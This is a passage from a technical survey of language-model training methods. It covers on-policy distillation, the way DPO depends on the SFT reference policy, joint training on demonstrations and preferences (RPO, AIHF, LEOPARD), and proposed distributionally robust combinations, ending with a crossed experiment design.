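Neither modification removes the factor $T$. The impractical estimator that does remove it compares policies through a function of their probabilities for whole answers. This function stays between −1 and 1, so a few hopeless answers cannot dominate the comparison. For a simplified model with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant by using more computation.

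### A teacher that scores the student's own text

DAgger deals with the learner's errors by having an expert label the states that the learner reaches. For a language model, the expert can be a larger model, which is more convenient than a human driver because it can assign probabilities to every token of a finished answer.

SFT on a teacher's answers is a form of distillation, the training of a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from the KL divergence between teacher and student on text from the teacher by replacing the teacher's full distribution with one sampled token and dropping the term that does not depend on the student. The student still learns only in states that the teacher reached.

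On-policy distillation trains on the student's states instead. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced it for language models and derived it explicitly from imitation learning with an interactive expert. Their algorithm, GKD, repeats these steps:

1. With probability $\lambda$, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset.
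2. The teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at every position of those answers.
3. The student takes a gradient step that brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's, with the text held fixed.

At $\lambda=1$, the student generates all the text. Unlike DAgger, GKD does not keep the student's old answers, and its labels are whole distributions rather than single actions. The student needs SFT first because the teacher's feedback is useful only on text of adequate quality.

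The user also chooses how to measure the difference between the two distributions. Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to three tokens, and a small student can either spread its probability evenly or give 0.96 to one of the good tokens and 0.02 to each of the others. The forward KL divergence, from teacher to student, is lower for the even student (0.32) than for the concentrated one (1.24). The reverse KL divergence is lower for the concentrated student (0.58) than for the even one (0.68). The concentrated student would write the bad token only 2% of the time, compared with a third of the time for the even student, but its output would be less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depends on the task.

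The GKD experiments used a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. On average, on-policy GKD improved the initial students 2.1 times as much as the baseline distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. The gains were smaller in general instruction tuning, at 2 percentage points on the BBH benchmark and 1 on MMLU.

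Many later versions use the reverse KL divergence and evaluate only the token that the student wrote. The token's reward is then

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student writes "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −4.1. This version is noisier than a comparison of full distributions but needs much less memory. For a 4,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full comparison involves 600 million probabilities per model. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise that compares only the tokens the student considers most likely.

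Developers now use on-policy distillation at scale. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the six smaller Qwen3 models were trained first on their teachers' answers and then on their own, scored by a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model from the company Thinking Machines Lab reached 70% on the AIME'24 mathematics problems with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, against 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This is the company's own comparison, and it concerns computing time rather than robustness.

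On-policy distillation is not DRO, because it has no ambiguity set. It addresses policy-induced shift on the training prompts and gives no guarantee for other prompts. Errors may also still grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bound covers interactive algorithms that choose the rule for each position from the expert's rules up to that position and the learner's earlier rules. Distillation that holds the student's text fixed during each update seems to be one of these. But the bound assumes separate parameters for each position, and its examples involve an exponentially small mismatch between the expert and the best available policy, so it may not describe real students well.

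### When the teacher's corrections fail

DAgger's guarantee is useful when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A teacher model may not be able to, because it too has learned mostly from text the student didn't write. After the student has written "It is Sydney", the teacher might correct the answer or continue with a fluent sentence about the harbour. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) identifies three failures of the sampled-token version of on-policy distillation, which are unreliable guidance on the student's partial answers, an uneven training signal across tokens, and differences in how the two models divide text into tokens. The paper's modified objective performed 19.8% better than the standard one across reasoning and agent tasks.

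The problem tends to get worse later in the answer. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's supervision becomes less faithful as the student's text gets longer. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which students' answers became longer, fell into repeated self-correction and failed to stop. It argues that training on a fixed set of the student's earlier outputs is often better than generating new ones throughout training. In DAgger's terms, this means collecting and labelling the learner's trajectories only once.

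A stronger teacher is not always a better one. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared larger teachers with teachers made by training the initial student further with reinforcement learning. After 200 updates, the distillation loss had fallen by an average of 25.1% with the larger teachers and 96.2% with the teachers derived from the student. They prove that, under regularity conditions, a student can recover a teacher if the two start sufficiently close. Their measurements do not establish why learning stalled with the larger teachers, and a smaller loss relative to a weaker teacher does not necessarily mean a better student.

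The most relevant result for DRO is in *Correcting or Continuing?*, where Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 and Phi-4 students only on competition mathematics problems that they currently failed. Accuracy on these problems fell in all eight configurations, even though the KL divergence from the teacher kept decreasing. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would change in the same direction with probability 0.0078. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when training did not concentrate on failures. A worst-case objective over prompts also shifts training towards the problems where the student does worst, so adding one to on-policy distillation could lower accuracy on those problems. A cautious version would limit how much weight the hardest prompts can gain and check that accuracy rises along with agreement with the teacher.

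## Training on demonstrations and preferences together

DPO measures every change against the model that SFT produced, so if that model is weak on some prompts, the weakness carries over into preference training. Developers can improve the SFT model before preference training, or they can train on demonstrations and preferences at the same time.

### What preference training inherits

Dividing the formula for the best policy, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, between two answers to the same prompt gives

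$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of about 0.09. If the other 0.91 went to "Sydney", the odds of the right answer were about one to ten. Preference training multiplies those odds by a factor that does not depend on the reference policy, so the final odds are a tenth of what they would have been from even odds. To make up for this, the reward advantage of "Canberra" must grow by $\beta\ln10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

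*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes the multiplying factor as $\big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If "Canberra" starts out ten times less likely than the other answer, 91% of raters have to choose it to make the odds even at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, 56% are enough, so a tenfold gap hardly matters in theory. But the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, so two answers can easily differ by a factor of $e^{50}$. Even at $\beta=0.1$, 99.3% of raters would then have to agree to make the odds even.

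Training also stops well before it reaches this optimum. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one, DPO corrects the order only when its loss on that comparison falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.58 if the rejected answer is ten times as likely, and to 0.007 if it is $e^{50}$ times as likely. In the paper's experiment with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time validation loss was lowest.

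Robust DPO makes the reference policy matter even more. In the earlier question, 70% of judges prefer A. If the reference policy gives A only once for every ten Bs, ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800, so the trained model gives A about 480 times for each B. KLDPO with a temperature of 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 2.2, so the model still gives B more than four times as often as A. A developer who plans to use robust DPO therefore has more reason to improve the SFT stage.

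Robust SFT could do this by putting more weight on neglected groups of prompts, which would raise the probability of their good answers before preference training starts, though perhaps not relative to the bad answers. In the same 2024 paper, fine-tuning several models on preferred answers alone hardly improved how well they ranked the pairs. SFT doesn't train on the rejected answer, so it can make a similar but worse answer more likely too. Robust SFT should help most where the model can't yet answer the prompt, and less where it has to choose between two fluent answers.

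Removing the reference policy is riskier. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a fixed reference can limit performance, but that training without one can make the model degenerate. A milder option is to adapt the reference to the preference data. *SpecAlign* (2026) adds a short round of SFT on 2,000 preferred answers before DPO, and reports more stable training than with DPO straight after general instruction tuning. This extra round doesn't optimize for a worst case, so any test of robust SFT should include it as an alternative that takes less compute.

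### A worst case over rewards

Another option is to keep an SFT loss during preference training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive such a loss from a game against an adversary. They want to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the estimated reward. Their adversary picks the reward function $r$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_b)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L_{\text{pref}}(r)\Big\}.$$

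Here $y$ is the policy's answer and $y_b$ comes from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The objective uses a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. The adversary chooses a reward $r$ that makes the policy score poorly relative to the baseline, while $L_{\text{pref}}$, the Bradley–Terry loss of $r$ on the comparisons, penalizes rewards that contradict the raters. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the weight on lowering the policy's score relative to this penalty.

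The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Under certain conditions on the class of rewards, such as convexity and compactness, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter, so the policy can respond to a fixed $r$.
2. The best response is the familiar $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its regularised reward is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves the problem of minimising $\eta\,\mathbb E[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_b)]+L_{\text{pref}}(r)$ over rewards.
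3. As in DPO, one can write the reward as $\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z_r$. The $Z_r$ terms cancel, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)$ contributes only a constant.

The result is an ordinary minimisation over policies:

$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(y_b\mid x)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline answers. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

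The two policies from the earlier example of pessimism about rewards show what the extra term does. They have the same DPO loss, but the first gives A a probability of 0.94, while the second gives it only 0.094 and mostly produces C, which nobody has judged. With A as the baseline answer, the SFT loss is 0.06 for the first policy and 2.36 for the second. In the game, the adversary can give C a very low reward without worsening the fit to the preference data, because no comparison includes C.

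The adversary here chooses rewards, as in BROIL, and every recorded comparison keeps its ordinary weight, so this is not DRO. Liu and colleagues do extend their guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest factor by which any prompt becomes more common. If one kind of prompt goes from 1% to 10%, the bound is ten times larger. Nothing in training reduces that factor, and the guarantee also requires the raters' true reward to stay the same.

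The guaranteed bound on the gap to any policy whose answers the dataset covers well shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ comparisons. The constants are again large. With rewards between 0 and 5 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is uninformative below about 22 million comparisons, even in the best case.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with $\eta=0.005$ and the preferred answers as the baseline:

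| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

GPT-4 chose RPO over DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly above 50%. The probability that the models gave to the preferred answers is better evidence for the theory. It continued to fall during DPO training, and RPO kept it notably higher.

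*RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write peer-review comments that lead to revisions, uses the same combination. It adds to the DPO loss a small SFT term on the preferred answers. In both cases, the SFT term uses answers from the comparison data, not a separate set of demonstrations.

### One reward for both kinds of data

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, do use both datasets at once. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for a single reward with parameters $\theta$:

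$$\max_\theta\ w_1\,\mathbb E_{\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$, with the usual KL penalty. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy for the current reward, then changes the reward to fit the data better. The demonstrations raise the reward of the expert's answers and lower the reward of the answers that the policy currently writes.

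Their argument against separate stages uses the same multiplication of odds as before. Suppose two answers are equally good. The first appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, but raters happen to prefer it in 6 of 10 comparisons. At $\beta=1$, RLHF multiplies even odds by 6 to 4 and gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, so the ten noisy comparisons determine the result. AIHF pools the counts and gets $(50+6)/(100+10)\approx0.51$. The results are the same if the ten noisy records are demonstrations and the other 100 are comparisons.

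Pooling assumes that writers and raters choose according to the same reward and with the same amount of randomness. It also protects against sampling noise more than against distribution shift. If 90% of 10,000 demonstrations favour answer A, and 100 comparisons from a neglected group favour B by 80 to 20, the pooled estimate for A falls only from 90% to 89.3%.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues also tried Direct AIHF, which adds an SFT loss on the demonstrations to the DPO loss and so has the same form as RPO. The first two columns below are scores from a reward model for Pythia-1B, with 10,000 demonstrations. The last is the average on six benchmarks for a Mistral-7B model:

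| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | Mistral-7B average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2% |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 | – |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8% |

AIHF did best throughout, but Direct AIHF fell behind RLHF once there were 10,000 comparisons. Adding the two losses therefore explains only part of the gain, and the explicit reward model seems to matter too. For Mistral-7B there is no real RLHF baseline, because Li and colleagues use the released model Zephyr-7b-beta (61.7%), which Liu and colleagues describe as trained with DPO. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO on these benchmarks comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

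Direct AIHF's average rose as the weight $w_1$ on demonstrations fell, from 63.5% at $w_1=0.01$ to 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. This is puzzling, because a weight of zero would give DPO, which averaged 63.2%. Perhaps the best weight is very small but not zero, or the Direct AIHF and DPO training runs differed in some other way.

The simulated robot experiments give clearer evidence of what demonstrations can add. Li and colleagues trained Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d on 10,000 high-quality demonstration samples and 20,000 preference samples of low and medium quality. On Hopper, the demonstrations had an average return of about 3,560, while the preferred behaviour in the comparisons reached only 3,025. RLHF started from a good BC policy and failed to improve it, while AIHF started from a random policy and ended with a higher return. A reward model trained only on mediocre behaviour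 has little basis for judging anything better, and the demonstrations provide examples of better behaviour. The results come from three runs per method.

Robotics researchers had combined the two kinds of data earlier, for instance by inferring rewards that were linear in chosen features. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extend the idea to neural reward models and to failed demonstrations. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, turns all feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above everything the learner has done, and failed ones rank below it. For each item $i$ in a ranking, the loss is the negative logarithm of

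$$\frac{e^{br_i}}{e^{br_i}+\sum_{k\text{ below }i}e^{br_k}},$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the better item. For a plain comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

When feedback was limited, LEOPARD significantly outperformed the standard method of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with preferences. The paper suggests that a learner trained in these two stages may forget, or never use, information found only in the demonstrations. All the feedback was synthetic, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. LEOPARD's ranking would be harmful with an unreliable demonstrator, because it places a bad demonstration above everything the learner does, including later behaviour that is better.

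Later work on language models continues in this direction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) shows how to learn a reward from demonstrations alone, and the overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents AIHF as a unified view of demonstrations and preferences. These methods make better use of a fixed dataset, but none of them trains for robustness to a shift in the data distribution.

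### Three ways to make both losses robust

DRO could be applied to this combination in at least three ways, all of which appear to be only proposals as of October 2026. Published robust methods provide the components for them, but optimize the worst case of only one loss at a time.

The simplest way to combine demonstrations and preferences is to run robust SFT first and then robust DPO. This needs no new algorithm and directly addresses the weakness in the reference policy. But the worst-case bound from SFT covers only the reference policy, and preference training then changes the model. Liu and colleagues observed that DPO can lower the probability of even the preferred answers, so the final model may do worse on the demonstrations than the SFT bound allows.

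The other two proposals train on both losses at once, so their bounds apply to the final model. Let $L_g^D$ and $L_g^P$ be the demonstration and preference losses in group $g$. A shared adversary picks one set of group weights for both:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{q\in\mathcal U}\ \sum_g q_g\big(L_g^D+L_g^P\big).$$

Separate adversaries pick their own:

$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\max_{p\in\mathcal U_D}\sum_g p_gL_g^D+\max_{q\in\mathcal U_P}\sum_g q_gL_g^P\Big\}.$$

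Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the adversaries may choose any mixture:

| | Demonstration loss | Preference loss | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shared adversary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Separate adversaries | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The shared adversary puts all the weight on group B. Group A's preference loss of 0.7 is about what DPO has before any training, so the model has learned nothing from A's comparisons. Yet those comparisons get no weight until B's total loss falls to 0.9. With separate adversaries, the model would train on B's demonstrations and A's comparisons. Limiting how far the group weights can shift makes the difference smaller. If a total variation radius of 0.2 lets either group grow from 50% to 70%, the objective is 1.04 with a shared adversary and 1.20 with separate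 ones.

The cause of the shift determines which adversary is more realistic. If group B's share of users rises after release, it rises in both losses, so training against separate adversaries guards against a combination of shifts that cannot happen. DR-BC's total variation ball has the same fault. Separate adversaries make sense when the two datasets have unrelated defects, for instance when the demonstrations cover too few topics and the comparisons come from too few countries.

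The closest published method, Jian and Yang's TPO, sets separate limits for groups, prompts and labels within one preference loss, but includes no SFT loss. A similar structure could combine the two adversaries here, which would use the same group shares for both losses but make separate, smaller shifts within each group.

A shared adversary also requires losses on comparable scales. If the demonstration loss is summed over 500 tokens, a difference of 0.6 per token between the groups becomes 300, and a difference of 0.4 in the preference loss no longer influences the weights. Averaging over tokens helps, and so would subtracting a reference model's loss in each group, as Re-Mix does.

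### Reasons not to combine them

The strongest reason to doubt using separate adversaries is that it doubles the pessimism, because it assumes both datasets are wrong in the worst way at the same time. If each bad shift had a 10% chance and the two were independent, they would coincide only 1% of the time. DPO is also already conservative, since it implicitly penalizes leaving the reference policy. A shared adversary removes the impossible combinations, but in the example it neglects A's comparisons.

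Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that existing robust versions of DPO are often too conservative even on their own. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only the preferences, not the prompts or answers. They show that this amounts to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and that it adds almost no computation. Applying the same principle to a combined method would mean letting each adversary make only the kind of change that developers expect. Blanchet and colleagues (2024) prove that double pessimism is efficient in distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning, although their proof does not cover two losses on a language model.

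Tuning also gets harder, since five candidate radii for each stage make 25 pairs to test. The joint versions need a weight between the losses as well. Developers could choose the SFT radius first and then the DPO radius, which takes ten trials instead of 25. This may miss the best pair, because robust DPO changes how much the reference policy matters. Group DRO without a radius avoids the search but assumes the most extreme shift between groups.

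Noisy examples can gain weight twice. Suppose one source contains garbled demonstrations and careless comparisons, and each of its two losses is higher by 1 than elsewhere. With exponential weights at a temperature of 1, an adversary that uses only one loss multiplies the source's relative weight by 2.7, while a shared adversary that uses the sum multiplies it by 7.4. When preference training follows SFT, errors from SFT carry over through the reference policy. If robust SFT makes a garbled answer ten times more likely relative to the good one, and preference training on wrong labels does so again, the garbled answer's relative likelihood rises 100-fold.

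Discarding the highest losses, as DORO does, or calibrating them first, as DoRA does, would reduce this effect. Having both kinds of data also lets developers check high-loss demonstrations in a way neither kind allows alone, by showing raters each one next to another answer. A demonstration that raters consistently reject probably deserves less weight, while one they prefer is a difficult but correct example.

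That check assumes that raters are right when they disagree with the writers, which may be false. Suppose doctors write long, careful answers to medical questions four times as often as short ones, and 80% of raters prefer the short ones. In staged training at $\beta=1$, the two preferences cancel and the model writes both kinds equally often. At $\beta=0.1$, only about one answer in 260,000 is long. With AIHF, the result would depend on the number of records on each side. Adding adversaries does not help, because no policy can make both losses low, and the worst case will keep involving the same conflict. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts for which questions. If the disagreement is between user groups instead, developers can name the group in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do.

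Preference training may not help. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that DPO did worse than plain SFT. The paper suggests that the rejected answers, which came from a strong model, may have been too close to the preferred ones, but it draws no general conclusion.

### A crossed experiment

A simple experiment could show whether using robust SFT and robust DPO together works better than using either alone. It would train the same base model in four ways, using standard or robust SFT followed by standard or robust DPO. It would also test the two SFT models without preference training.

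*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment without the robust methods, comparing SFT alone, DPO alone and the two in sequence. Its published DPO loss omits the reference policy, so the loss itself cannot reproduce the handicap described above. The crossed experiment should use the full loss, with each model's own SFT stage as the reference.

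Group DRO would be the most practical robust method for a first version. It works for both losses, has no radius to set, and can use the same groups in both stages. The flow-constrained methods would add nothing in single-turn text, where they reduce to BC. A second version could use Xu and colleagues' WDPO or KLDPO for the preference stage.

All the models would then face the original conditions and three shifts:

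| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Topics that made up 5% of the training prompts make up half | Raters and tools | Win rate on the rare topics |
| Groups | Raters from a 10% minority become the majority | Prompts and tools | Win rate as that minority judges it |
| Tools | Errors rise from 5% to 20% of tool calls | User requests and raters | Share of tasks completed |

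The raters should be people whose group membership is recorded, because a reward model cannot show how a real minority would judge an answer. The tool shift needs demonstrations and comparisons that include some failed tool calls, because reweighting the data cannot create them. The tool shift also provides a check on the judges, because task completion does not depend on anyone's taste.

The quantity of interest is the interaction. Let $y_{SR}$ be the result with standard SFT and robust DPO, and name the other three in the same way. The interaction is then

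$$(y_{RR}-y_{SR})-(y_{RS}-y_{SS}).$$

The interaction is the benefit of robust SFT when robust DPO follows it, minus the benefit when standard DPO follows. The KLDPO calculation at the start of this section implies that it is positive, because robust DPO does less to overcome a bad reference, but doubled pessimism would make it negative. With win rates near 50%, a 5-point difference between two models equals two standard errors at about 800 judgements per model, while a 5-point interaction needs about 1,600. Training runs also vary, so each combination needs several seeds.

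Every combination should get the same amount of tuning, on shifts that do not appear in the final test. Otherwise the robust versions could score higher just because they were tuned more or tuned on the test shifts. Three further comparisons would help explain the results. The first replaces robust SFT with a short round of ordinary SFT on preferred answers, as in *SpecAlign*. The second uses RPO to test whether a plain SFT term does as well as either worst-case objective. The third repeats the four main combinations with 20% of the preference labels reversed and some of the demonstrations garbled.

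The experiment should also record the probabilities each SFT model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers, and how many wrongly ordered pairs DPO corrects. If robust SFT improves the final results without raising the initial odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, the benefit comes from something other than the reference policy. If it raises those odds but ordinary DPO reaches the same result from either SFT model, developers who use ordinary DPO can skip robust SFT.
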